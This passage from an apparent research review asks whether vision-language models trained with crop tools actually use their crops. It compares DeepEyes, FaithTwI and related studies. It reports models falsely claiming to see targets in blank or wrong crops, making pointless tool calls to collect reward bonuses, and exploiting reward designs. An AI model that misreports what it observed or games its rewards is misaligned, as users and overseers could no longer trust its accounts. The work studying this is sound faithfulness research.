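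The run also used DeepEyes's rewards, including the tool-use bonus, so its results cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the rewards. A model that could answer from the full image would still receive a bonus for calling the tool.

Zheng and colleagues also chose DeepEyes's questions with some care. They removed those that Qwen2.5-VL-7B always or never answered correctly, and kept questions about fine visual detail only if they were solvable with the correct region. This last check shows that a crop is enough to answer the question, but not that the model needs one. A question that the model usually gets right from the full image could still pass. They also ran the check only once, before training, and did not apply it to the chart and general reasoning questions.

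### Selecting questions that need a crop

Zhao and colleagues trained a model, FaithTwI, to put their explanation into practice. They first needed questions about details too small to read in the full image. They divided high-resolution pictures into tiles and used SAM3, a model that outlines objects named in a text prompt, to find objects no larger than 64 by 64 pixels. They then used a vision-language model to generate questions from close-ups of these objects. One question is about the colour of the lower part of a waste bin next to a bald man at an outdoor market.

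Automatic checks removed questions that had an ambiguous target, an uncertain answer, or an answer that the question writer could guess without the picture. About 13,000 questions remained, each labeled with the correct crop or crops, $V^+$.

Before training on a question, they test whether the correct crop helps the current model. With $\pi_t$ for the model at training step $t$, they select the question if

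$$\mathrm{acc}_{\pi_t}(I, V^+, q) - \mathrm{acc}_{\pi_t}(I, q) \ge \delta,$$

where acc is the share of correct answers and $\delta$ is a minimum improvement greater than zero. The model answers directly in both conditions, without calling the tool, so the result doesn't depend on how well it can aim. During the training rollout itself, the model gets only the image and the question and must find the right region on its own. In the beach example, the word question would show an improvement of 0.60 and would almost certainly pass, while the colour question would show one of 0.02 and probably fail.

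Only 22.6 per cent of the checks ended in selection, surprisingly few for questions designed to need a close look. A question can fail because the model doesn't need the crop or because it can't answer even with the crop, and the overall rate doesn't separate the two. The rate stayed between 17.9 and 27.9 per cent over the 40 training steps and fell only slightly. Useful questions therefore did not run out quickly, at least in a short run on questions this hard.

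Another 7.5 per cent of the data consists of unanswerable questions. To make them, Zhao and colleagues blurred the evidence in the picture, covered it with another part of the picture or filled it with grey, and changed the correct answer to "cannot be determined". They made the same edits to irrelevant parts of other pictures, so that the model couldn't treat every visible edit as a sign that the question was unanswerable. On the unanswerable questions, an ordinary outcome reward encourages the model to admit that evidence is missing, because "cannot be determined" is the correct answer.

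Finally, correct answers without tool calls can get an extra reward of 0.2, on top of the 0.9 for being correct. This applies only if at least 6 of the 12 rollouts for a question are correct and at least 3 of those didn't call the tool. If all 12 are correct and well formed, and 4 of them answered directly, those 4 get an advantage of about +1.41 and the other 8 get about −0.71. DeepEyes's bonus would instead have favoured the 8 that called the tool.

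This reward is meant to make the selection more accurate. A model that calls the tool on every question gets little practice at answering directly, so testing it without the tool may underestimate how well it can answer from the full image. The selection rule would then pick questions that don't need a crop.

### What FaithTwI learned

Human labels on a sample of FaithTwI's responses to replaced crops gave a recognition accuracy of 90.5 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent from the full test. When the first image showed the wrong region, the model zoomed again in 92.4 per cent of cases. Its accuracy with its own crops was 93.3 per cent, but only 22 of those crops missed the target. The model made a false claim about 4 of the 22, which is too few to give a reliable error rate.

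FaithTwI also gained from using tools, scoring 77.3 per cent on HR-Bench 8K with them and 71.5 per cent without them. At the start of reinforcement learning, tools had hurt its accuracy, which was 62.4 per cent with them and 68.8 per cent without them. Accuracy therefore rose during training by 14.9 points with tools and 2.7 points without them. A version trained on the same data without tools reached 70.6 per cent, which suggests that the questions alone don't account for the full model's score.

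The training-question explanation predicts this result. The result is only indirect evidence of causal use, because removing the tool removes both the call and the crop. A test with random crops would be needed to isolate the effect of the crops' content. But if the crops provided no useful evidence, the shortcut from call to answer would have to be unusually helpful to produce a gain of nearly six points.

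FaithTwI differs from DeepEyes in its questions, its rewards and its cold start, so comparing the two finished models can't show which difference made FaithTwI more truthful. The ablations, in which Zhao and colleagues removed one or two parts of the method at a time, are more informative.

### What the ablations show about the questions

The table includes HaloQuest, a visual hallucination benchmark in which many questions assume something false about the picture. All figures are percentages. Dashes mark the variants that had almost stopped using the tool, which have no recognition or HaloQuest results.

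| Variant | Target recognition | HR-Bench 8K | HaloQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5 | 77.3 | 70.7 |
| No tool-free reward | 92.6 | 74.8 | 56.7 |
| No selection and no tool-free reward | 91.9 | 71.9 | 62.0 |
| No selection | – | 71.5 | – |
| DeepEyes's questions, no selection | – | 69.0 | – |
| No unanswerable questions | 91.5 | 74.6 | 31.7 |
| No cold start | 51.9 | 73.3 | 34.2 |

The cleanest test of selection compares the two variants without the tool-free reward, since both kept calling the tool on nearly every question. Selection raised accuracy on HR-Bench 8K by 2.9 points but target recognition by only 0.7, which is well within chance on a benchmark of 191 questions. On HaloQuest, the variant with selection did worse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that selection and the tool-free reward jointly improve faithfulness, and the full method does have the best figures. But the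 two together raised recognition by 2.6 points, from a level that was already high.

That result doesn't rule out the explanation, because the variants without selection still trained on questions about tiny objects. If most of the benefit comes from training on hard questions at all, picking the best ones at each step would add little.

Training on DeepEyes's questions would be a much better test. If easy questions cause false claims, a model with FaithTwI's cold start should begin to make such claims when it trains on DeepEyes's questions. Zhao and colleagues ran this variant, but by step 13 it called the tool in fewer than 1 per cent of rollouts, so it had hardly any crops to describe. The variant without selection fell below 1 per cent by step 24. Both variants had the tool-free reward, which favours direct answers when the model can give them, and neither had the selection rule to exclude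 questions the model can answer directly.

The collapse in tool use supports part of the explanation. With the same cold start and reward formula, the model kept using the tool when its training questions required it and stopped when they didn't. But giving up the tool is a sensible response to easy questions, and it is a different problem from calling the tool and misdescribing what it returns.

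Removing the unanswerable questions from training lowered HaloQuest accuracy by 39 points, to 31.7 per cent, but lowered target recognition by only 3 points. Training questions can therefore have a very large effect on whether a model reports in its final answer that something is missing. Whether it reports this about a crop mid-rollout seems to depend mostly on something else.

### The cold start

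The result from the variant without a cold start is the hardest to reconcile with the training-question explanation. This variant had the same questions, selection rule and rewards as the full method, yet it made false claims about 96.3 per cent of the crops that missed the target. Its prompt even included instructions for checking whether each zoomed image contained the detail it was looking for, and for what to do if it didn't. Selecting questions on which the correct crop helps was therefore not enough to prevent false claims.

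A possible reason is that training on hard questions gives a model much more practice at reading good crops than at rejecting bad ones. Once the model learns to crop the right region, its crops will usually contain the target, so it can be right most of the time while assuming that every crop does.

The cold-start examples taught the missing behaviour directly. After each crop, they describe the image, state how much of the target is in view, and only then give an answer or a new region to zoom into. A judge model wrote this text around real crops and checked it against them, and Zhao and colleagues checked samples by hand.

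In the examples of recovery from a miss, the first crop might land beside the target or on a featureless area. Training skipped the turns that requested these crops, so the model learned to recognise a miss without learning to request bad crops.

The cold-start examples contain the same kind of statement that the recognition test checks, so they partly taught the behaviour it measures. This doesn't make FaithTwI's descriptions any less truthful, since it had to judge new crops in new pictures. But it makes a score of 94.5 per cent poor evidence that the right questions alone lead a model to truthful descriptions.

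A cold start doesn't guarantee truthful text either. Pixel Reasoner's cold start used 7,500 examples, many with bad crops, and CodeV's used 333,000, yet both models' descriptions of crops are unreliable. The content of the examples probably matters more than their number. FaithTwI's output included a claim to see the target for 0.7 per cent of grey images and no black ones, possibly because its training included featureless areas. The figure for Pixel Reasoner was about 95 per cent for each colour.

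The ablations don't include the model after the cold start but before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning improved, preserved or reduced its truthfulness. FaithTwI's truthfulness also had less time to decline, since its 40 steps involved about 184,000 rollouts, compared with about 328,000 in the run where DeepEyes developed its bad habit.

*ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that habits from a cold start can survive reinforcement learning. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, both of which could either choose crop coordinates themselves or have an object detector find the region. One version learned from examples by a larger model that chose its coordinates by eye. The other learned from examples selected because each step helped a committee that included models of its own size. This second version used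 the detector on 29 to 35 per cent of questions in three high-resolution benchmarks.

The version that copied the larger model never used the detector before reinforcement learning, and afterwards used it on at most 0.5 per cent of questions in each benchmark, although both versions went through the same training. Here too, rewards for good outcomes did little to introduce a useful behaviour that the cold start had left out, though this result concerns the choice of tool rather than the truth of the text.

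### Other ways to use tool benefit

Several groups now measure whether a tool helps on each training question. They mostly do this to raise accuracy or avoid wasted tool calls, and the results are only partly relevant to faithfulness.

*AdaTooler-V* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calculates a Tool Benefit Score, which is accuracy with tools minus accuracy without them, over eight attempts each. It uses the score to scale the reward instead of to select questions, so tool use is rewarded where the score is positive and penalised where it is negative. Accuracy on V\* was 89.8 per cent with this method and 87.0 per cent with ordinary GRPO after the same cold start.

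AdaTooler-V measures the benefit of tools on a model with 72 billion parameters but trains one with 7 billion, which may need crops that the larger model can do without. Its reward for tool use grows with the number of calls, up to a maximum, and doesn't depend on what the crops show or whether the answer is correct, so on a question where tools help, a useless crop earns as much as a good one. The paper reports accuracy but not faithfulness, so we don't know whether the trained model describes its crops truthfully.

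Mao and colleagues measure the benefit of tools on the model they are about to train, after its cold start. For each question, they collect 16 answers without tools. If at most 8 are correct, they make tools available and collect 8 more rollouts. A question gets a tool-use bonus of 0.5 if at least two of these rollouts are correct with a tool and at most one is correct without it. The bonus is 0.2 if only one is correct with a tool, and questions the model usually answers directly get no bonus. They fix these bonuses before reinforcement learning, so the bonuses can go out of date as the model improves, unlike the selection rule for FaithTwI.

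Mao and colleagues also trained a version with a bonus of 0.2 for tool use on every question. It made more pointless calls, such as redisplaying the unmodified image or rotating it for no reason, and scored lower on all nine benchmarks. The two versions had different bonuses but the same training questions, so easy questions alone can't explain the extra pointless calls. The cause was rewarding tool use on questions that didn't need it. However, they counted kinds of tool calls, and a model that makes fewer pointless calls can still misdescribe the results of its other calls.

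Filtering the questions only once, before training, may not be enough to ensure that a model needs its tools. Zhao and colleagues list DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes that manipulates images by writing code, among the models whose training data was filtered by tool benefit. Yet Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, found that 93.2 per cent of the problems it solved with tools could also be solved by the same model without tools or by a separate model trained to reason only in text.

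They then edited DeepEyesV2's rollouts on real-world images. When they kept the tool calls but blanked out the results, whether the model answered correctly stayed the same on 90.0 per cent of questions. When they kept the results but removed the calls, the figure was 82.8 per cent, about the same as with no tools. DeepEyesV2's answers seem to depend more on having made a call than on what the call returned, even though its developers had tried to choose questions where tools help.

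### How far this replaces the reward explanation

The two explanations, the reward and the training questions, are mostly parts of the same one. Whatever the question, an outcome reward cannot distinguish a correct rollout that uses its crop from a correct one that ignores it. How much this matters depends on how often a rollout can ignore its crop and still be correct, which the question determines. DeepEyes was trained with a reward that ignored the content of its crops, on many questions it could answer without them, and each of these problems would have been less harmful without the other.

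They do differ on the remedy. If the reward is the main problem, researchers should score the intermediate steps. Zhao and colleagues argue that the right data can make this unnecessary, and they have a good case on causal use. FaithTwI gained 5.8 points from its tool on HR-Bench 8K with no process reward and no tool-use bonus. Evidently, outcome rewards can train a model to benefit from its crops if the questions require them and the cold start has trained it to use them.

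The evidence on truthful description supports neither explanation in its simple form. The variant without a cold start had carefully selected questions and no tool-use bonus, yet it made false claims almost as often as DeepEyes. So false claims require neither easy questions nor a bonus for calling the tool. That variant and DeepEyes both started from a model that often claimed to see absent targets, and both were trained without examples of how to do better and with a reward that didn't depend on the text.

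A better experiment would give several models the same cold start and train them on either DeepEyes's questions or the synthetic ones, with and without DeepEyes's tool-use bonus. The bonus should keep the model calling the tool on easy questions, so there would be crops to describe. If false claims then returned only with DeepEyes's questions, that would directly support the training-question explanation, which now lacks direct support.

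## The case that models improve without needing the images

Ma, Zhang and colleagues argue in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* that training with a crop tool mostly improves what a model can do from the original image. As the model gets better at reading the full picture, a crop could help on fewer questions. Its crops might then leave most answers unchanged, even if the model uses them well when it needs them.

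Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on about 15,000 questions. Roughly four fifths came from the training data for Thyme and Mini-o3 and mainly concern high-resolution images. Qwen3-VL's developers had already trained it to crop and zoom, but Qwen2.5-VL had no such training. Ma and colleagues tested both models at 21 checkpoints on V\*, the two versions of HR-Bench, and the easy, medium and hard parts of VisualProbe. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question once with the tool available and once without.

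The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no bonus for using tools. DeepEyes's crops might add little accuracy because such a bonus taught it to make pointless calls, but that can't be the reason here. Extra runs with a small bonus showed the same general pattern. Outcome rewards could still be part of the problem, because a correct rollout got the same score whether or not it used its crop.

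### Splitting the improvement in two

Let $A_{\mathrm{w}}(t)$ be the accuracy at checkpoint $t$ with the tool available, $A_{\mathrm{wo}}(t)$ the tool-free accuracy, and $G(t)$ the first minus the second. The improvement with the tool is then the sum of two parts:

$$A_{\mathrm{w}}(t) - A_{\mathrm{w}}(0) = \underbrace{A_{\mathrm{wo}}(t) - A_{\mathrm{wo}}(0)}_{\text{tool-free}} + \underbrace{G(t) - G(0)}_{\text{tool-induced}}.$$

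The table gives the average accuracy on the six benchmarks, in per cent.

| | Qwen2.5-VL, start | Qwen2.5-VL, end | Qwen3-VL, start | Qwen3-VL, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 48.36 | 63.36 | 52.99 | 69.31 |
| With the tool | 41.93 | 65.35 | 61.24 | 74.23 |
| Difference, $G$ | −6.43 | +1.99 | +8.25 | +4.92 |

With the tool available, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy improved by 23.4 points, as its tool-free accuracy rose by 15.0 and the tool's advantage grew by 8.4. Qwen3-VL improved by 13.0 points, as its tool-free accuracy rose by 16.3 but the tool's advantage shrank by 3.3. So crops came to matter less for Qwen3-VL during training, but not for Qwen2.5-VL.

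At the start of training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 6.4 points lower with the tool than without it, and removing this deficit accounted for about three quarters of its tool-induced improvement. Describing the tool in the prompt while forbidding its use lowered the score by 5.8 points, so most of the deficit probably came from the prompt and not from bad crops.

Ma and colleagues summarise each run with a "tool contribution ratio", which adds up the size of each part over the whole of training and ignores its sign:

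$$S_{\mathrm{tool}} = \frac{\int |G(t) - G(0)|\,dt}{\int |A_{\mathrm{wo}}(t) - A_{\mathrm{wo}}(0)|\,dt + \int |G(t) - G(0)|\,dt}.$$

The ratio was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, from which they conclude that the tool-free part captures over 70 per cent of the learning. The ratio shows that tool-free accuracy changed much more than the tool's advantage did. But Qwen3-VL's tool advantage shrank, so 0.22 isn't the share of the model's improvement that came from the tool. The ratio also doesn't measure how useful the tool was, since a tool that added a steady 20 points from the first checkpoint to the last would get a ratio of 0. Qwen3-VL's tool still added 4.9 points at the end.

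### Gains and harms

Large effects in opposite directions can cancel to a small net difference, so Ma and colleagues split $G$ into four terms. A call gain is a question that the model gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it, and a call harm is the reverse. Schema gains and schema harms are the same changes on questions where the tool was available but the model didn't call it. The schema is the tool's description in the prompt. $G$ is the two gains minus the two harms.

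The next table is a hypothetical example with 100 questions.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 40 | 60 |
| Call gain | +6 | +4 |
| Schema gain | +2 | +1 |
| Call harm | −8 | −3 |
| Schema harm | −3 | −1 |
| Right with the tool available | 37 | 61 |

At the start, the model gets 60 questions wrong without the tool. It calls the tool on half of them, and a fifth of those calls lead to a right answer, which makes 6 call gains. At the end, it calls the tool and succeeds at the same rates, but it gets only 40 questions wrong without the tool, so there are 4 call gains. The model has not become better at using the tool to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. The tool's net effect still rises from −3 to +1, because the harms fall from 11 to 4.

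The real models roughly followed this pattern. On questions that Qwen2.5-VL could answer without the tool, its tool calls ended in a wrong answer 39.8 per cent of the time before training and 4.4 per cent afterwards. For Qwen3-VL the rate fell from 15.7 to 6.8 per cent. On questions that the models failed without the tool, the share of calls that led to a right answer rose from 9.7 to 13.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and fell from 41.1 to 36.6 per cent for Qwen3-VL, but the confidence intervals overlap for both models. Ma and colleagues conclude that training teaches models to "safely coexist" with the tool rather than to master it.

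The questions a model fails late in training are harder than those it failed at first, so a flat success rate could hide some progress. Tool calls did become much more successful on the questions that the models had failed before training. But by then the models could answer many of those questions without the tool, and the success rate of calls improved little on the rest.

### The same training without a tool

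If most of the improvement is tool-free, training without the tool should produce about as much improvement. Ma and colleagues repeated both runs with no tool access during training. Qwen2.5-VL reached a tool-free accuracy of 64.4 per cent, compared with 63.6 after training with the tool, and Qwen3-VL reached 67.8 per cent, compared with 68.1. (The paper gives the 68.1 figure as 69.3 elsewhere, a discrepancy larger than either difference.) Across all the checkpoints, the results of the two kinds of training differed by less than 2 points on average.

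Training with crops therefore didn't teach the models to read the full image any better than ordinary training on the same questions did. Crops may have contributed just as little to the rise in DeepEyes's tool-free accuracy.

The control doesn't show that the tool is useless, though. Training and testing with the tool gave Qwen2.5-VL only about one point more than training and testing without it, but the gain for Qwen3-VL was more than six points.

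### Where the crops failed and where they helped

Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions to see why cropping helped with so few hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL had failed these questions without the tool both before and after training, and still failed them after training with the tool available. It had called the tool on only 99 of them. In 52 of those cases the crop was wrong, in 37 the crop showed enough for a person to answer but the model answered incorrectly, and in 10 the target was still too small or unclear after enlargement. The researchers also checked 100 of the 271 questions on which the model didn't call the tool, and judged that it should have called it on 82.

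Qwen2.5-VL still needed crops on these questions. It often didn't request one, and when it did, it usually got the wrong region or failed to use the right one. The sample contains only failures, so we can't estimate from it how common such mistakes are overall, but they limit how much we can explain by saying that the model no longer needs its crops.

The successful calls support the same conclusion. Two doctoral students and Gemini 3 Pro examined every call gain from the final checkpoint and judged whether the call had helped. The humans and Gemini agreed that it had in 174 of 187 cases for Qwen3-VL (93.0 per cent) and 52 of 82 for Qwen2.5-VL (63.4 per cent). So when a call corrected Qwen3-VL's answer, the crop nearly always showed something relevant. This is decent evidence that the crops caused the corrections, but not proof, because the judges could see the correct answer and the model's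 explanation, and an answer can change for some other reason even when the crop looks sensible. Some of the remaining gains may be due to chance, since a different prompt can change an answer that the model is unsure of.

Both models had the same training here, so the gap between 93.0 and 63.4 per cent probably comes from differences between the starting models. Before the experiment, Qwen3-VL could already crop images, and the tool raised its accuracy on the medium part of VisualProbe from 23.5 to 37.7 per cent.

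### Redundant crops and unfaithful text

Ma and colleagues measured whether crops add accuracy, which is a different question from whether the reasoning is faithful. They didn't replace any crops or check what the models wrote about them.

Suppose a model can already identify the red bucket in the full beach photograph but crops it anyway and writes "The enlarged view shows a red bucket". The crop doesn't improve accuracy, but the sentence is true, and the model might well have changed its answer if the crop had shown a blue bucket. Another model could gain a lot of accuracy from its good crops and still write that the target is visible in the bad ones.

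Redundancy explains well why replacing a crop often leaves the answer unchanged, but not why a model would write that the target is visible in a plain black image. A model that doesn't need the crop could just as easily write that the crop is black. At most, redundancy explains why the false statement doesn't lower the reward. It also fits poorly with DeepEyes's calls on questions where its answer was uncertain, because most of those calls also had practically no effect on its preference.

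### What tools let a model solve

Guo and colleagues found even more overlap between tool use and direct answering for Thyme than for DeepEyesV2. Either Thyme without tools or their separate text-only model also solved 96.0 per cent of the problems that Thyme solved with tools. (The text-only model still sees the original picture but never gets a crop.)

Using two substitutes inflates the overlap, because only one of them has to be right. The overlap for DeepEyesV2 drops to about 85 per cent when the model itself is the only substitute and only questions on which it called a tool are counted. DeepEyesV2 was right with tools and wrong without them on 9.3 per cent of those questions, and wrong with tools and right without them on 9.4 per cent. The tools therefore changed a fair number of answers but had almost no net effect on accuracy.

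The text-only model helps separate the effect of tools from the effect of training. It started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used data from the same source as DeepEyesV2, but a larger model had rewritten the tool-using examples as plain reasoning. Trained without any crops, it matched DeepEyesV2 with tools, scoring 83.2 per cent on V\* against 82.2, and 72.5 on HR-Bench 8K against 72.3. Guo and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't a strict control because they filtered and rewrote the data.

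On ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, the text of the tool calls seems to matter. DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1 per cent with tools and 87.1 when the researchers kept the calls but blanked out the results. It scored 80.2 when they kept the results but removed the calls, and 83.3 without tools. Its calls are pieces of code that may contain numbers the model has just read from the chart, in which case they would serve as useful notes.

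Thyme's answers stayed slightly closer to normal when the researchers kept the tool results than when they kept the tool calls. This is weak evidence that the returned images mattered, because on real-world pictures the gap was only 0.2 points and Thyme called a tool in 255 rollouts, compared with 2,195 for DeepEyesV2.

They also found that a model can use a tool result it doesn't need. A judge model picked out rollouts in which the tool supplied new and correct information that the model then used. DeepEyesV2 could solve 59.7 per cent of those questions without tools, and Thyme 79.4 per cent. In these cases the tool doesn't extend the set of problems the model can solve, but the model's reasoning may still be faithful.

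### Calls that return no picture

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* that most of the improvement comes from the text of the tool call, where the model writes what it is looking for and where before it receives the crop.

To test this, they fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 example rollouts from DeepEyesV2's training data. One version received images from its tool calls. The other, TextCall, received a fixed note in place of each of those images in both training and testing, so the missing images were unlikely to lower its accuracy merely by being unfamiliar. The table also includes the starting model and gives accuracy in per cent.

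| Model | V\* | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, direct answers | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Starting model, with tools | 62.8 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuned with returned images | 78.5 | 69.8 |
| TextCall | 78.0 | 71.2 |

The returned images clearly weren't necessary for this level of accuracy. But the starting model did better than both fine-tuned versions when it answered directly, so there is no gain over direct answering to attribute to either the images or the text. Fine-tuning recovered most of the accuracy lost to the tool-using format, much as it did for Qwen2.5-VL in the experiments of Ma and colleagues.

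Two of Shao and colleagues' own checks also suggest that the text adds little. In a smaller experiment, they trained TextCall on examples with parts of the text removed and averaged its accuracy over three benchmarks. Accuracy was 73.1 per cent with the full text and 71.6 with both the reasoning and the code removed. The full text was therefore only 1.5 points better than no text, and it was worse on two of the three benchmarks. Accuracy was lower with only the reasoning (66.3) or only the code (61.8), which looks like evidence that both parts matter. Shao and colleagues explain the higher score without either part by saying that the model then falls back on answering directly, which is plausible but doesn't change how little the full text added.

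In the other check, they trained Qwen3-VL-8B on examples with either correct crop coordinates or coordinates shuffled between examples. Average accuracy was 78.3 per cent with correct coordinates and 78.6 per cent with shuffled ones. If the text of a call helps by recording where to look, training on correct coordinates should have led to higher accuracy than training on shuffled ones.

Shao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the opening reasoning and code from 1,000 training rollouts. Gemini answered 73.1 per cent of the questions correctly from this text alone, and 73.5 per cent from the original picture alone. But the text comes from rollouts about that picture, so it can describe what the picture shows. They searched the code for the final answer and found it in only 5 cases, but they don't report searching the reasoning, where models often state an answer early. The comparison also uses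 the original picture rather than the crop, so it doesn't directly test what a returned crop adds.

They then continued training both versions with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and format. The version with real images had stopped calling the tool by step 300. TextCall was still calling it on about 75 per cent of questions at step 800, even though its calls had never returned an image. This was a single pair of runs, but it shows that a model can keep calling a tool that returns no images, even without a bonus for calling it.

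Shao and colleagues also mention that the version trained on code without reasoning acted as if it had observed regions it never saw. They don't measure how often this happened, but this version had only supervised fine-tuning, so the reinforcement learning rewards in their experiment can't have caused it.

### Crops as a way to write training questions

In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) moved the crops from the model's reasoning to the preparation of its training data. Large teacher models looked at small crops, wrote questions about them, and voted on the answers. The researchers then trained smaller models, called ZwZ, to answer the same questions from the full picture, with a box drawn around the relevant region. At test time, the models had no box and no tool.

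On V\*, the two versions of HR-Bench and MME-RealWorld, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 76.5 per cent when it answered directly and 79.1 with its official tools. The ZwZ model trained from it averaged 81.9 without tools. Among models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ZwZ version averaged 75.9, Mini-o3 76.1 and DeepEyes 74.4.

The questions written from crops are better than most, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much ordinary training questions can improve a model. Wei and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on DeepEyes's questions without tools. Its accuracy rose from 74.6 to 80.1 per cent on HR-Bench 8K and from 86.4 to 88.5 per cent on V\*. With its official tools instead of this training, the model scored lower on HR-Bench 8K (78.0) but higher on V\* (90.1). Together with the control by Ma and colleagues, this is good evidence that much of the improvement reported for crop-using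 models comes from reinforcement learning on suitable questions.

The pixels of the crops still had some influence, because the teachers saw them when they wrote the questions. When the teachers worked from full pictures instead, the trained model averaged 66.9 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 70.9 for the full method. Most of that difference came from the box, since the model averaged only 68.0 per cent when the questions were written from crops but the box was left out.

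Training didn't make crops redundant either. Wei and colleagues built ZoomBench, a benchmark that includes the correct crop for each question. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.9 per cent from the full picture and 63.1 from the correct crop. The trained model, ZwZ, scored 58.1 and 73.4. The gap narrowed from 25 points to 15, but the correct crop would still have helped on many questions.

### When the full view is too coarse

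How much a crop adds depends on how much detail the model already has. *Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (2026) tests crops with very few visual tokens, in some cases only 98 per view, whereas Zhao and colleagues allowed up to 10,240 for the full image. It reports that adding a zoomed second view raised accuracy on V\* and HR-Bench in all 27 combinations of model, benchmark and token budget, by 2.1 to 14.1 points. Extra tokens alone don't explain the gain, since at the two smaller budgets two views were 1.8 to 7.0 points more accurate than a single view with twice as many tokens. The method helped least on charts and scene text that the model already read well from a single view.

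Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, built a synthetic test from grids of muffins and chihuahuas, in which the correct region is always known. Of their measures of crop quality, how much of that region the crop covered correlated most closely with success on the task. We would expect this if the model needed the crop's content, but difficult grids could also cause both bad crops and wrong answers.

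The training questions and the cold start probably matter as well. By the same calculation as before, 12.2 points of FaithTwI's improvement on HR-Bench 8K during reinforcement learning were tool-induced, about half of them from removing an initial handicap, and only 2.7 were tool-free. Ma and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Neither group gave a bonus for tool calls, so outcome rewards evidently don't always favour tool-free improvement.

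## Experiments that change the reward

To test how much the reward matters, researchers can train the same starting model several times and change only the reward. Comparing finished models can't show this because they differ in too many other ways. If outcome and format rewards cause unfaithful reasoning, a better reward should produce more faithful reasoning.

### Four rewards from one starting model

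Liu and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of this kind. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,840 example rollouts from Pixel Reasoner's cold-start data, all but 140 of which contain crops. They then trained the resulting model on DeepEyes's questions with four different rewards:

- correct answers and format only;
- Pixel Reasoner's curiosity-driven reward, with its bonus for using the tool;
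- their own reward, which also favours crops that are sufficient and small;
- their own reward without the part that favours small crops.

As before, their full reward is $r_{\mathrm{acc}} + r_{\mathrm{format}} + \alpha \, r_s \, r_m$. Qwen2.5-VL-72B judges sufficiency ($r_s$). The minimality factor $r_m$ is the group's average number of crop tokens divided by the rollout's own. They capped $r_m$ at 2 and set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the last term adds at most 1 to the reward. That term doesn't depend on the trained model's answer, so a rollout that crops the bucket and then answers "blue" still receives it.

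Suppose all eight rollouts for the bucket question are correct and have sufficient crops. Four crop the bucket, using 300 visual tokens each, and four use the entire photograph as the crop, using 1,200 each. The average is 750, so $r_m$ is 2 for the bucket crops (2.5 before the cap) and 0.625 for the full photographs. The extra rewards are 1 and 0.31, which give advantages of +1 and −1. Without minimality, all eight rollouts get the same extra reward, so training doesn't favour the bucket crops. It may even favour the full photograph on other questions, because a crop of the whole image always includes the target.

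The table gives the results on V\*. Sufficiency and reliability are percentages of the rollouts that called the tool. Area is the total area of a rollout's crops, as a percentage of the picture.

| Reward | Sufficiency | Reliability | Area of crops | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 28.8 | 20.0 | 14.9 | 1.43 |
| Curiosity bonus | 7.9 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 0.99 |
| Sufficiency and minimality | 75.9 | 61.3 | 4.3 | 1.00 |
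| Sufficiency only | 58.1 | 25.7 | 199.2 | 2.00 |

With the full reward, the model's crops were sufficient much more often, although they covered less than a third of the area. With the curiosity bonus, sufficiency fell sharply. Without the minimality reward, the model learned to request almost the entire picture twice, and Liu and colleagues also found that training became unstable.

These figures are stronger evidence than the training curves in the same paper. Qwen2.5-VL-72B both gave the reward and scored the curves, so a rising curve could mean only that the model had learned to produce what Qwen scores highly. GPT-4o, which took no part in the training, scored the results in the table. It could answer from the crops in 145 of 191 rollouts from the model trained with the full reward, compared with 49 of 170 from the model trained with answer and format rewards. A gap that large is unlikely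 to come from one judge's biases or an unlucky training run.

The pattern is weaker on HR-Bench. On the 4K version, sufficiency was 35.2 per cent with answer and format rewards, 27.0 with the curiosity bonus and 51.4 with the full reward. On the 8K version, it was 26.9, 21.4 and 44.7. The full reward helped on all three benchmarks, but the bonus's effect can fairly be called a "collapse" only on V\*.

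### What the judge can see

The run without minimality also shows that the sufficiency score depends on whether GPT-4o can read the evidence, as well as on whether the evidence is there. The crops from that run showed practically the whole picture, so they contained everything needed to answer, but GPT-4o answered only 58.1 per cent of the V\* questions correctly from them.

The full reward produced crops that were easier for a judge to read than the complete photograph, which helps explain some of the improvement. Such crops are also useful to a person checking the answer. But because the score depends partly on how easily the judge can read a crop, a low score doesn't prove that the crop lacked the evidence. Low reliability scores are also inconclusive. The judge accepted only about a quarter of the answers as supported by the whole picture, and it is hard to believe that the other three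 quarters were really unsupported.

Small crops work less well when a question involves several objects. On such questions in the 4K version of HR-Bench, GPT-4o judged the crops sufficient in 32.3 per cent of rollouts with the full reward and 61.3 per cent without minimality. The full-reward model's accuracy on these questions was 59.0 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent for Pixel Reasoner and 65.8 per cent for DeepEyes. A reward for tight crops may lead a model to leave out things it needs to compare, but these results from finished models aren't enough to establish that.

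Overall accuracy on the 4K version depends on which rollouts are counted. Among rollouts with a crop, the full-reward model scored 72.4 per cent, below both DeepEyes (76.3) and Pixel Reasoner (76.1). On all questions, it scored 72.5, still below DeepEyes but slightly above Pixel Reasoner (71.8). Pixel Reasoner doesn't always crop, and it was more accurate on the questions where it cropped. On all questions in V\*, the full-reward model scored 91.1 per cent, DeepEyes 89.0 and Pixel Reasoner 85.9.

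More relevant crops improved accuracy modestly at best. We would expect this if the models could already answer many of the questions from the original picture.

### Better crops and causal use

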